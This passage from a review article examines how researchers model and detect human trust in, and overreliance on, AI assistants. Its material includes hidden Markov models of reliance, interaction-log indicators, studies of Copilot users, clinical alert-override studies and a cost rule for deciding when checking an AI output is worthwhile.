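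Once the analyst has the probabilities, she can also look for the single most likely sequence of states, a task called decoding. The standard tool is the Viterbi algorithm. For the clerk's acceptance followed by an override, there are only four possible sequences:

| States at the two decisions | Probability of this sequence and these choices |
| --- | --- |
| Low, low | 0.108 |
| High, high | 0.021 |
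| High, low | 0.019 |
| Low, high | 0.002 |

The best explanation is that she was in the low state both times. After she accepted the first time, the running estimate favoured the high state, but her later override makes the low state more likely for that decision too. Someone reviewing last week's log can revise earlier estimates this way, but software that issues warnings during the work must act before the later decisions are made.

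### Twenty income predictions

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, fitted a hidden Markov model to the decisions of 245 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant saw 20 profiles, each listing seven facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI system's answer appeared alongside each profile and was right on 15 of the 20. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. They earned 10 points for a correct decision and lost points for a wrong one, with 127 participants losing 5 points (low stakes) and the other 118 losing 20 (high stakes).

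Li and colleagues' model has the same structure as the clerk's, but its probabilities vary with the circumstances. The starting state depends on the first task and the participant's background, including age, education and familiarity with AI, among other things. The chance of changing state and the chance of accepting the AI's answer both depend on the current profile, the stakes, whether the participant accepted the AI's previous answer and whether that answer was right. They tried between two and six states and chose three, using a criterion that balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters.

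The researchers compared the model with five others. Three were general-purpose prediction methods: logistic regression, a set of decision trees and a neural network for sequences. The fourth was based on the assumption that people estimate the AI's accuracy from its recent record and then weigh the points they could win or lose by accepting. The fifth represented trust as a number that rises and falls by a fixed formula. The researchers fitted each model to data from four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone had been in a test group.

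The hidden Markov model predicted individual decisions better than the other models. The scoring method averaged performance on acceptances and rejections, so a model couldn't do well by predicting acceptance every time. The fixed-formula trust model sometimes did equally well at predicting what share of participants would accept, but was significantly worse at predicting what a particular person would do.

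Li and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time to see which information mattered. Performance dropped significantly when they removed the previous outcome from the calculation of either the chance of changing state or the chance of accepting. The profile and the stakes mattered less, and removing them from the calculation of the chance of accepting made no significant difference. They concluded that experience with the AI affects acceptance both directly and through the hidden state, whereas the task and the stakes affect it mainly through the state.

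The model is awkward to apply to workplace logs because they usually lack the previous outcome, which was the most useful information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not carry over to settings without immediate feedback. They never removed feedback from both parts of the model at once, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would perform without any.

High stakes made people slightly more likely to stay in the same reliance state, by 1.6 percentage points for the low state, 4.3 for the medium state and 2.6 for the high state. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences. If they are real, raising the stakes makes people a little less likely to start accepting nearly everything, but also a little less likely to stop once they have started.

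### Where the names of the states came from

Li and colleagues named their states "low", "medium" and "high" trust by ranking them on how often they calculated that people in each state would accept the AI's answer. They surveyed participants about their backgrounds at the end of the experiment but didn't ask how much they trusted the AI. "High trust" here means a person tends to accept often. It would be circular to say that someone accepted because her trust was high if the only evidence of her trust is that she accepted.

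Some of the results are hard to interpret as trust. When participants in the low state accepted the AI's answer, they were about 19 percentage points more likely to stay in that state if the answer turned out to be right than if it turned out to be wrong. Success should raise trust, or at least not keep it low. One possible explanation is that outcomes also affect acceptance directly in this model, so some of the benefit of a success may appear there rather than in the hidden state. If so, the hidden state captures only part of what people normally mean by trust.

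Participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so the acceptances include cases where they would have chosen the same answer without it. The model can account for some of this because it includes the facts in each profile, but unlike Tejeda and colleagues' model, it doesn't estimate each person's unaided judgement.

### Letting the task and the machine drive the state

In an "input-output" hidden Markov model, outside events influence the hidden state. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) used one to study people supervising a simulated robot that took objects from grocery shelves. The supervisor could let the robot carry on or interrupt it and take over with a joystick, and the robot sometimes asked for help. The inputs were the task's difficulty (whether obstacles were in the way), the robot's decision to try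 or to ask for help, and the robot's latest success or failure. The researchers fitted the model to data from 33 college students, who each supervised 71 attempts.

On hard tasks, supervisors let the robot carry on 94% of the time in the high state and 43% in the low state. On easy tasks, the figures were 100% and 97%. If the two states were equally likely at first, letting the robot attempt a hard task would raise the probability of the high state to 0.69, but an easy task would raise it only to 0.51. The same should be true of an office log, where a hundred acceptances of routine letters may contain less information about the reviewer than a handful of acceptances of difficult ones. A model that ignores difficulty will give every acceptance the same weight.

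A failure on an easy task moved supervisors from the high state to the low state with a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for a failure on a hard task. A success on a hard task moved them from low to high with a probability of 0.64, but a success on an easy task never did. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that a robot can repair trust by asking for help on hard tasks. But the estimated probability of a move from low to high after such a request was 0.13, with an uncertainty of 0.17, so the data are consistent with no effect.

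The researchers did more than most to justify calling the state "trust". Supervisors rated their trust in the automation from 0 to 10 after the robot cleared each shelf, and the researchers did not use these ratings to fit the model. The estimated probability of the high-trust state tended to rise with the ratings. This supports the name much better than the frequency of acceptance does, although the estimates varied widely at middling ratings and nobody gave a rating below 3.

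### Choosing an action from the estimate

A partially observable Markov decision process adds actions and rewards to a hidden-state model. The software can't observe the person's state directly, so it uses the probability of each state to pick the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

For the grocery robot, the calculated policy was to always attempt easy tasks and to ask for help with hard ones unless the probability of the high state was above about 0.73. In a second experiment with 18 supervisors, this policy achieved a median score of 84 points, compared with 69 for a policy that ignored trust. The difference was significant, but it doesn't show how much the estimate of trust contributed, because the robot with the lower score never asked for help. A fairer comparison would have used a robot that asked for help just as often, but at random.

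Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, used the same approach to decide how much information to show people. Participants searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen and tried to finish as fast as possible. Before each building, a robot recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour, but participants who met gunmen while wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time. It could give only its report and recommendation, add a danger reading, or add both the reading and seven thermal images that participants could inspect.

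The model had two hidden conditions, trust and workload, each either low or high. It inferred trust from whether participants followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to respond. The researchers fitted it to data from 196 people and tested the resulting policies on another 197. When the researchers gave correct decisions much more weight than speed, the software showed the thermal images once the probability of high trust became very high.

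Always showing the images led to the best decisions but slow responses. The adaptive policies fell between always showing the most information and always showing the least, on both decision quality and speed. They let a designer choose a useful compromise between the two, but they didn't beat the best fixed setting on either measure.

The estimates behind these policies are an extreme case of the naming problem, because the model's trust state is almost the same thing as the person's most recent choice. In the "low trust" state, participants rejected the advice 99.71% of the time, and in the "high trust" state they followed it 97.87% of the time. If both states are equally likely at first, one rejection would cut the probability of high trust to about 2%, and one acceptance would raise it above 99%.

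A participant's choices may have little to do with her opinion of the robot. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds in heavy armour. A participant with no thermal images would therefore have done best to wear heavy armour whatever the robot recommended. The model would have put her in the high-trust state whenever the robot recommended heavy armour and in the low-trust state whenever it recommended light armour, even if her opinion of it never changed. Participants didn't know how often the robot was wrong, but they knew the penalties. Akash and colleagues noticed that people followed heavy-armour advice much more readily, and attributed this to caution.

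### Estimating trust from the machine's record

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, avoided the problem of interpreting acceptances by not using them. They modelled trust as a number between 0 and 1 that changes when the person sees the machine succeed or fail. Their model uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. It has two parameters, α and β, and the predicted level of trust is its mean:

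trust = α/(α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger, amount to β. Suppose a success adds 20 and a failure adds 50. A person with α = 80 and β = 20 has a trust level of 80/100, or 0.80. A success would raise it to 100/120, or 0.83, while a failure would lower it to 80/150, or 0.53. After long experience with the machine, α might be 800 and β 200. Trust is still 0.80, but a failure now lowers it only to 0.76. The formula reproduces three findings from earlier experiments: current trust depends on previous trust, failures usually affect trust more than successes, and trust becomes more stable with experience.

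Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after every trial. For each person, the model used the ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, together with data from everyone else. Its typical error was 0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, though Guo and Yang had removed the behavioural information those models could normally use. When Guo and Yang's model received a new rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

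Because the model predicts ratings, its output can more reasonably be called "trust" than the states in Li and colleagues' model. However, it can't detect a change in how someone works. If a clerk stops opening files, the model's estimate of her trust will stay the same unless the AI's record changes or she gives a different rating. Like Li and colleagues' model, it also assumes that the person sees immediately whether the AI succeeded.

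### Prompting people who seem to rely too much

A system can act on behaviour without estimating a hidden state. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed a rule for situations where people choose between doing a task themselves and leaving it to a machine. Someone who chooses the machine presumably thinks it is better at the task. If the machine is actually worse, the rule classifies the choice as over-trust.

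They tested the rule with an online drone simulator in which participants looked for potholes at checkpoints. At each one, participants could rely on automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. Automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather, but its reliability fell to 50% when a storm began after the sixth checkpoint. An on-screen indicator showed the change. The software issued a prompt if a participant chose automatic inspection when it was the worse option and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

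Of the 194 participants, 116 inspected enough checkpoints to be included in the analysis. Most of the others had accidentally flown the drone away from the route. One group received no prompts, and the other four received different kinds.

| Prompt | Inspected manually, good weather | Inspected manually, bad weather | Correct results, bad weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
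| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without prompts, people barely changed their behaviour, despite the storm and the indicator. All four groups with prompts inspected significantly more checkpoints themselves in bad weather than in good. Compared with no prompt, only the written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", significantly increased manual inspection in bad weather. It also significantly improved a measure of how well participants and the drone together distinguished damaged roads from sound ones. The differences in the share of correct results weren't significant.

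The experiment is good evidence that a timely message can change behaviour when a constantly visible indicator doesn't. It is weaker evidence about detection, because the researchers controlled the drone's reliability and assumed that everyone was better than 50% at spotting potholes. Participants averaged well above that, but the software would have wrongly flagged anyone who was worse. No group received messages at random times, so the benefit of good timing is unknown. In a workplace, it would be hard to know that the AI had become less reliable than the person, and an employer who knew that might switch the AI off.

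Later systems were designed to predict the effect of a prompt before showing it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which predicts whether a person will rely on the machine and uses that prediction to decide when to display the machine's confidence.

### Reliance on language models

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested adaptive help with a real language model, Llama 3.1. Participants answered science questions, saw the model's answer and could change their own. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In the adaptive version, the AI added an argument for its answer when trust was below 5 and an argument for the other answer when trust was above 8.

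Each version had 30 participants. On questions where the person and the AI initially disagreed, people made correct decisions at moments of low or high trust 67.8% of the time with adaptive help and 58.4% without it. When trust was high and the AI was wrong, people switched to its answer 42.4% of the time with adaptive help and 56.4% without it. In related experiments with a simulated AI, arguments against the AI's answer generally helped more when shown only at moments of high trust than when shown every time.

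Participants in these experiments reported their trust after every question, so the software didn't have to infer it. The results therefore show what a system could achieve with a good estimate of trust. Such an estimate is hard to get. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the history of each interaction, but none of their methods could reliably identify when it was high or low.

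A hidden state can also change within a single decision. *From Text to Trust (2025)* models people who read a language model's analysis of a decision over several rounds. The task and the AI's recommendation determine the initial state, and each round updates it based on the analysis the person sees and whether she agrees with it. This suits advice given as several paragraphs of argument, where a single accept or reject would describe the person's response poorly. But the state combines everything that has influenced the person so far, so it is even harder to equate with trust, let alone with a lack of checking.

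Recent work is no more careful with its terms. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need! (2026)* assumes that people follow their own judgement when they are confident and otherwise follow the AI with some probability, which it defines as trust. It also uses "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but a manager who reads that an employee's "trust" is 0.9 could easily take it for a finding about the employee's attitude.

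### Why a good prediction doesn't identify the state

A model is identifiable if only one set of values could have produced the data. With a long enough log, an analyst may be able to determine the numbers in a hidden Markov model, such as the acceptance rates of 95% and 60% in the clerk's example, but she can't determine from the log what the two states represent.

Suppose a different clerk reads every claim with the same care all day. The claims reach her in batches of varying length, averaging ten. She agrees with the AI 95% of the time in batches of simple claims and 60% of the time in batches of complicated ones. If the batches change at random with the same probabilities as before, her log will follow the same model as that of a clerk who drifts in and out of checking. Both explanations will predict the next acceptance equally well, and collecting more accept and override events won't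 separate them. The analyst would need other information, such as the difficulty of each claim.

When a hidden state improves predictions, something that helps predict the next choice persists from one decision to the next. This could be trust or complacency, but it could also be tiredness, a deadline, a run of similar cases, an instruction from a supervisor, or knowledge of how the AI performs. *Learning to Trust (2026)* uses a model in which people gradually learn how accurate an AI is at each level of confidence it reports. The model matched 75% of participants' decisions about whether to rely on the AI, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who accepts more of an AI's confident answers because she has learned that they are usually right has a good reason to do so, even if she checks less than before.

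Even models without a lasting state can predict well. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) treated each decision separately and modelled how AI assistance changes the weight people give to different facts. This model also outperformed its competitors, on a task about predicting diabetes. Since both models did so, outperforming a set of competitors is weak evidence for a particular account of how people think. The two experiments used different tasks and competitors, so they don't show which model is better.

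Asking people directly provides more evidence, but it has a similar problem. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with an AI's help. After every decision they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of cases. Some of these people may have learned nothing from the outcome. Others may have changed their minds too little to bother moving the rating, or may have been rounding to a convenient number. Biswas and colleagues point out that an analyst can't distinguish between these possibilities from an unchanged rating.

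Frequent overrides don't rule out complacency. A clerk who overrides the AI on four claims in ten by hunch, without opening any files, would stay in the low-reliance state all day.

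## Evidence from timing, copying, editing and ignored outputs

A more detailed trace might distinguish a clerk who overrides the AI on a hunch from one who reads every file, by recording which files each clerk opened and for how long. Software can log scrolling, pauses, copying, pasting, typing and switches between windows, which cover much of the time when a person could be checking. These logs are more direct evidence of checking than an accept event, but they are still indirect, because a person can scroll through a page without reading it.

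### Turning events into features

Raw events are too fine-grained to use directly, since one sweep of the mouse can produce many entries. Analysts merge them into actions and then calculate features, which are numbers that describe a stretch of behaviour. Suppose a clerk is shown a draft letter. She opens the customer's file at 12 seconds, returns to the draft at 40, changes one figure and accepts the letter at 50. Her features might be 50 seconds to a decision, 28 seconds in the file and one edit. A colleague who accepts the letter at three seconds, without opening the file or editing, would have 3, 0 and 0.

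*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* used a more elaborate version of this method to look for behaviour associated with overreliance. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities, worked with a GPT-4 chatbot on one half of the screen and a task page on the other. A browser extension recorded their mouse and keyboard activity and counted three seconds without input as idleness.

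The researchers described each action with 37 numbers: 15 for its type, one for its time, two for the page it happened on, and 19 for details such as the length of pasted text. They then cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, starting a new window every second.

An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, reduced each window to 64 numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped windows with similar numbers. Neither step used information about overreliance, so the clusters represented only recurring kinds of behaviour.

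### Five patterns of behaviour

Participants had 15 minutes for each task. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, make 11 errors about the article and 20 about Copenhagen, and defend its answers if challenged. For the summary and the trip, a participant's overreliance score was the share of these errors that ended up in the final answer. For the ranking, the score was based on how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

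The analysis produced 154 clusters. The researchers kept 54 that passed two tests of consistency, and 18 of those had significantly high or low overreliance scores. The researchers then examined typical windows by hand and described five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | 1–3 times a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
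| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Pattern not found | Only scrolling and pauses on the task page near the start |
| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | 3–4 switches between pages in ten seconds | One look at the answer, then several rankings in a row |
| Moving around the text | Summary | Rapid scrolling, then a long copy or paste | Repeated clicking, typing and deleting in specific places |
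| Pausing before a question | Ranking | A long pause, then typing and deleting in the chat window | Pattern not found |

Most of these fit what one would expect of people who check a lot or a little, but the last one doesn't. It came from nine participants, who seem to have doubted the chatbot's answer and questioned it. One reported disagreeing with the chatbot and discussing the reasons until "it convinced me". These people overrelied, but they do seem to have tried to check, by questioning a chatbot that had been instructed to defend its mistakes. A detector that treated long pauses as a sign of care would have missed their overreliance, and one that learned from this study to treat long pauses as a sign of overreliance might flag people who were thinking.

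### How far the patterns can be trusted

Every window inherited the score for the whole task, so a 15-minute task produces 841 one-minute windows, starting a second apart, with the same score. If someone read the article closely for ten minutes and then pasted in the chatbot's summary, the windows of close reading would count as high overreliance. Because the windows overlap, a handful of people can also supply thousands of nearly identical ones, which makes statistical tests look much stronger than they are.

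For the summary and the trip, the score divides the number of errors in a participant's answer by the number the researchers planted, including any that the participant never used or saw. Someone who took only two sentences from the chatbot would therefore get a low score even if they checked neither. Part of the link between pasting and overreliance is also built into the score, because pasting a paragraph copies its errors into the answer.

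The tests for keeping a cluster were also weak. One required that the overreliance scores of its training and test windows did not differ significantly (p > 0.05). But two quite different groups can pass that test if there are few data, so passing isn't evidence that they are similar. The other test was more useful because it limited the difference between the two averages to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the researchers chose that limit by trial and error.

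It matters a great deal whether the test windows came from new people. The researchers report in the appendix that they validated the autoencoder by leaving out one participant at a time, but they don't report splitting the clustering data by person. If they split it by window, a test window could share 59 of its 60 seconds with a training window from the same participant, and would have the same score. The two windows would then agree even if the pattern didn't generalize to other people.

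The researchers write that they had too little data to build a predictive model, and they report no rates of correct or false alarms. I'd treat the five patterns as candidate indicators that still need testing. I'd put most weight on editing after pasting, because someone who changes a particular word in pasted text has usually read at least that part.

### Checks that come after acceptance

Edits show that people do some of their checking after accepting an output. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 21 programmers using GitHub's Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. Each programmer worked on a task for up to about 20 minutes, then watched a recording of the session and labelled every stretch between logged events with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or verifying a suggestion.

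Mozannar and colleagues found that verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Measuring only how long a suggestion stayed on screen before the programmer accepted it would miss much of this work. Counting the other activities nearly doubled their estimate of the time people spent dealing with the assistant.

Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before fully checking it, planning to return to it later. They used the label "deferring thought" for this 61 times, and accepted roughly 350 suggestions in all. Some deferred because they wanted to see the code with its normal colour highlighting, which Copilot's grey preview lacked. Others received a function one line at a time and couldn't judge the first line until they had seen the rest. In 54% of cases, the next activity after deferring was verifying.

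Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. A quick accept followed by an edit is therefore reasonable evidence of a late check. A quick accept with no edit is ambiguous, because the programmer may have read the code afterwards and found nothing wrong. Analysts using acceptance time should follow the accepted text for a while before drawing conclusions.

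The programmers labeled their own behavior, which is a strength because only they knew what they were thinking. But the list had no category for accepting code with no intention of checking it. Programmers could write in their own labels, but they did so only three times, and never for this. The study shows that a fast accept isn't always a sign of complacency, but it can't show how often it is.

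### Resemblance between a text and the AI's suggestion

Writers may take ideas or phrases from an AI without pasting anything. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried to measure this from the finished text. They asked 47 people to read a short story and complete one analytical and one creative task, with an AI suggestion for one of the two. They then compared each response with the suggestion on shared words, grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment.

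The simplest measure is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If two texts use 300 distinct words between them and share 30, the result is 0.10.

Two people writing about the same story will share words anyway, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the AI's suggestions with responses from people who had seen no suggestion. Word overlap averaged 0.093 for these people and 0.108 for those who had seen a suggestion. Most of the overlap would have occurred without the AI, much like the agreement between doctors and AI diagnoses that Campagner and colleagues found. Responses written after seeing a suggestion were also significantly closer to it in structure and sentiment, but not in meaning.

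The effect was clearer in the analytical task, where the AI supplied a complete answer instead of an outline. Word overlap rose from 0.104 to 0.128, but the two groups' scores still overlapped a lot. If the scores followed a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the averages would misclassify about a third of the people in each group. That error rate might be acceptable for studying how a writing tool affects its users as a whole, but it is too high for accusing an individual user.

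All of the suggestions were accurate, so following them was not overreliance as defined here. Welzel and Vincent therefore call what they measured "adoption". A writer who skims a suggestion, rewords it and repeats its mistakes would produce text that looks more independent than that of a writer who weighs every sentence and keeps most of them.

### Counting the steps a person saved

Padmakumar and colleagues calculate an offloading score by simulating the same work without AI. A language model turns a session recording into a list of *n* steps. Another model then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps a person would have needed to do it alone, which gives a workflow of *m* steps. The score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*.

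Suppose a developer takes six steps, four alone and two with AI. The model replaces the first AI-assisted step with four human steps and the second with two. The simulated workflow has 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 steps, so the score is (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4. If the model had divided the first AI-assisted step into eight smaller steps instead of four, the score would have been (14 − 6)/14, or 0.57, even though the developer's behavior was the same.

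The simulated steps are therefore crucial. The researchers asked 20 developers to judge five replacements from their own sessions. The developers rated more than 60% of these as reasonable (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) and about 15% as unreasonable. Scores also changed little when the researchers used a different model or reworded some of the steps. This suggests the method is consistent, but it could still be wrong about what a particular developer would have done.

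In one example, a developer accepted several AI edits to make a page work on phones. The model replaced this step with nine, which included trying the page at different screen sizes and running automated tests. The score alone doesn't show whether the developer also tested the page later. If they did, the simulated workflow would include the testing twice and the score would be too high. If they never did, the "saved" steps would include the checks that an auditor cares about most.

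As described earlier, developers with a one-hour limit had significantly higher scores than those with four hours, but the groups did not differ significantly in their own ratings of mental load (p = 0.881) or in the share of AI code they kept. In the same recordings, AI-assisted steps made up 16.4% of the workflow in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group, also a significant difference (p = 0.03). Counting those steps is simpler than simulating the alternative and might have been nearly as informative.

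Time pressure is also an indirect test of the score. Nobody measured how much checking each developer should have done, so the result can't show that the score measures complacency.

A high offloading score is not enough to conclude that a developer understands the finished code poorly. Across all 40 developers, the correlation between offloading and understanding, as measured by a quiz about the code, was only −0.145. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out the cluster of 11 people who had moderate-to-high offloading scores and good understanding. Leaving out people who don't fit a trend usually makes it look stronger, so −0.145 is the safer guide for judging a new developer.

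Five of those 11 had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with it. The highest score among them was 0.65. But some developers with high scores and poor understanding said in interviews that they hadn't known certain features were in their code, or that they had asked for a "typical" version of something and never checked the result. That sounds much more like complacency, but it took a quiz and interviews to find it.

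The researchers also used a model to label what developers did with each AI output. In the one-hour group, developers reused 25.6% of outputs directly and "rejected" 15.6%. In the four-hour group, the figures were 11.9% and 22.8%. The researchers interpret this as more selective use by people with more time. However, they instructed the model to label an output as rejected when there was no clear sign that the developer had used it. An output that a developer studied and turned down would therefore get the same label as one that the developer never read.

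### Ignored outputs

A person may leave an output unused because she never saw it, rejected it, or is putting it off. Only some of these reasons involve a lack of checking. The best evidence on telling them apart comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors and logs their responses. Many warnings come from fixed rules instead of AI, but the logs raise the same problem. A doctor who dismisses a warning without reading it has failed to check it, even though she hasn't followed it.

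Doctors override between 49% and 96% of alerts and are frequently right to do so, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, cite an estimate that US clinicians dismissed about 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug events in 2014, and that about 5.5 million of these dismissals, or roughly one in ten, were inappropriate. By that estimate, an analyst who treated every dismissal as a lapse would have been wrong about roughly 90% of them.

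Viewing time looks like a better guide, because nobody can read a paragraph in half a second. Wang and colleagues examined 66,049 alerts shown to 1,152 physicians at a hospital campus in Singapore. Each alert prompted the physician to consider removing a urinary catheter that had been in place for a long time. Physicians dismissed 91.2% of the alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one second. The average response time fell from 5.90 seconds at a physician's first alert to 2.43 seconds at the 60th.

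A dismissal in under a second almost certainly means that the physician didn't read the alert that time, though she may have read it before. The alert came back whenever she opened the patient's record, until she ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. On average, a physician received about eight alerts for the same patient. By the eighth, she might have known what it contained and already decided that the patient needed the catheter. Viewing time is more informative for an output the person hasn't seen before, such as a new draft letter.

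Wang and colleagues argue that habit explains many of the dismissals. They calculate habit strength with a formula that updates after each alert:

new strength = old strength + *a* × (response − old strength)

The response is 1 for a dismissal and 0 for anything else, and *a* sets how fast the habit forms. With *a* = 0.1 and a starting strength of zero, ten dismissals in a row raise the strength to 0.65, and acting on the next alert lowers it to 0.59. Physicians with greater habit strength were more likely to dismiss the next alert, even after the researchers controlled for stable differences between physicians.

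But habit strength is an average of past responses, weighted toward recent ones, so the result shows only that dismissals tend to follow dismissals. Habit would produce that pattern, but so would a series of patients who still needed their catheters. The hidden states of reliance posed the same difficulty, since a good prediction didn't show what the state was.

Later actions can help show what a dismissal meant. Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, followed 154 patients in Geneva whose doctors had overridden a warning that their combination of drugs could disturb the heart's rhythm. The alert offered only two choices, "continue" and "cancel", so the log could not record a decision to continue and monitor the patient. Yet within seven days, 138 of the patients had an electrocardiogram, the test that would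 reveal the problem. Doctors changed the drugs of only three patients.

The records don't support the conclusion that most doctors responded to the warning, because the drug risk was the recorded reason for only five electrocardiograms, and 66 had no recorded reason. Many older hospital patients would have had the test anyway, and the study had no comparison group without alerts. Simona and colleagues also found that 72 of the 154 alerts appeared only because of drugs prescribed for use as needed, which patients had often not taken recently. Some of the overrides may have been sensible responses to a system that overstated the risk.

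Later actions can also change how an acceptance should be interpreted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert prescribed the same drug again. The researchers reclassified these cases as overrides if the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours.

What a user does right after seeing an output can also be informative. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary care doctors had opened. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 55% of alerts that recommended a medication, but after 28% of those that only gave information. When they didn't open the record, they left the alert on screen for a median of 15 seconds, which is long enough to read a short message. So when an output doesn't call for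 further action, the lack of one is weak evidence of neglect.

Analysts need a longer record to judge whether users ignored outputs that can be postponed. If an analyst counts each postponement as a refusal, a doctor who postpones a reminder four times and then deals with it will seem to have ignored 80% of her reminders. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* instead followed alerts through each patient's stay. Of 11,428 alerts, 6,413 (56%) later disappeared, including 81% of drug interaction alerts and 48% of duplicate prescription alerts. A doctor may have acted late on an alert that disappeared, but the treatment may also have ended.

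Outputs that nobody saw are the hardest to identify. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described some alerts that they hadn't noticed and others that they had recognised and dealt with by mental shortcut. They often dismissed both kinds quickly. A log can confirm that an alert was on the screen, but not that anyone looked at it. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* recommends eye trackers, which would at least show whether a doctor's gaze had reached the text.

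## When frequent acceptance is not complacency

Even eye-tracking data showing that a reviewer never looked at a draft wouldn't prove she was complacent, because some drafts aren't worth reading. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar point in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Someone supervising several displays can look at only one at a time, so even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will miss a fault that comes and goes while she is looking elsewhere. They argued that, to call her complacent, an investigator must work out how often an ideal observer would have looked at that display, then show that she looked less often.

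Without such a standard, the reasoning is circular because it blames the missed fault on the operator's complacency and then uses the missed fault as proof of that complacency. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, object that the label serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor system design may be responsible.

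Researchers used signal theory to set the standard for how often someone should check a moving gauge, as Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, an observer can follow a signal by sampling it more than twice per cycle of its fastest component. If a needle's fastest cycle takes 20 seconds, the observer therefore needs to look slightly more often than every ten seconds.

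### A rule for when to check

Drafted letters don't oscillate, so they need a different standard. Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss avoided by catching it and *c* the cost of the check. The reviewer pays *c* every time she checks, and avoids the loss only when there is an error and she catches it. On average, a check pays for itself when

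*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 2% of an insurance company's AI-drafted letters contain an error, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, worth $1. If a mistake in a letter acknowledging a claim costs about $20 to fix, checking the letter saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $20 = $0.32 on average. That is less than the $1 the check costs, so the reviewer should accept the letter unread. She should read a settlement letter, because a mistake there costs $500 and checking saves $8 on average. At these rates, a check is worth its cost when a mistake would cost more than $62.50.

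Accepting 50 acknowledgements unread follows the rule, but accepting 50 settlement letters unread costs the company an average of $7 per letter. The accept events look the same in the log unless it records the type of letter.

Checking is also a matter of degree. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who use AI, in which early checks catch the obvious errors and deeper checks, such as redoing the work or asking an expert, cost more and more. The rule then applies to each additional step. If a glance at an acknowledgement costs $0.10 and catches 40% of errors, it saves $0.16 and is worth doing. The full check would catch another 40% and save another $0.16, but it would cost an additional $0.90. The best policy for these letters is therefore to glance at each one, which produces a log of very fast accepts.

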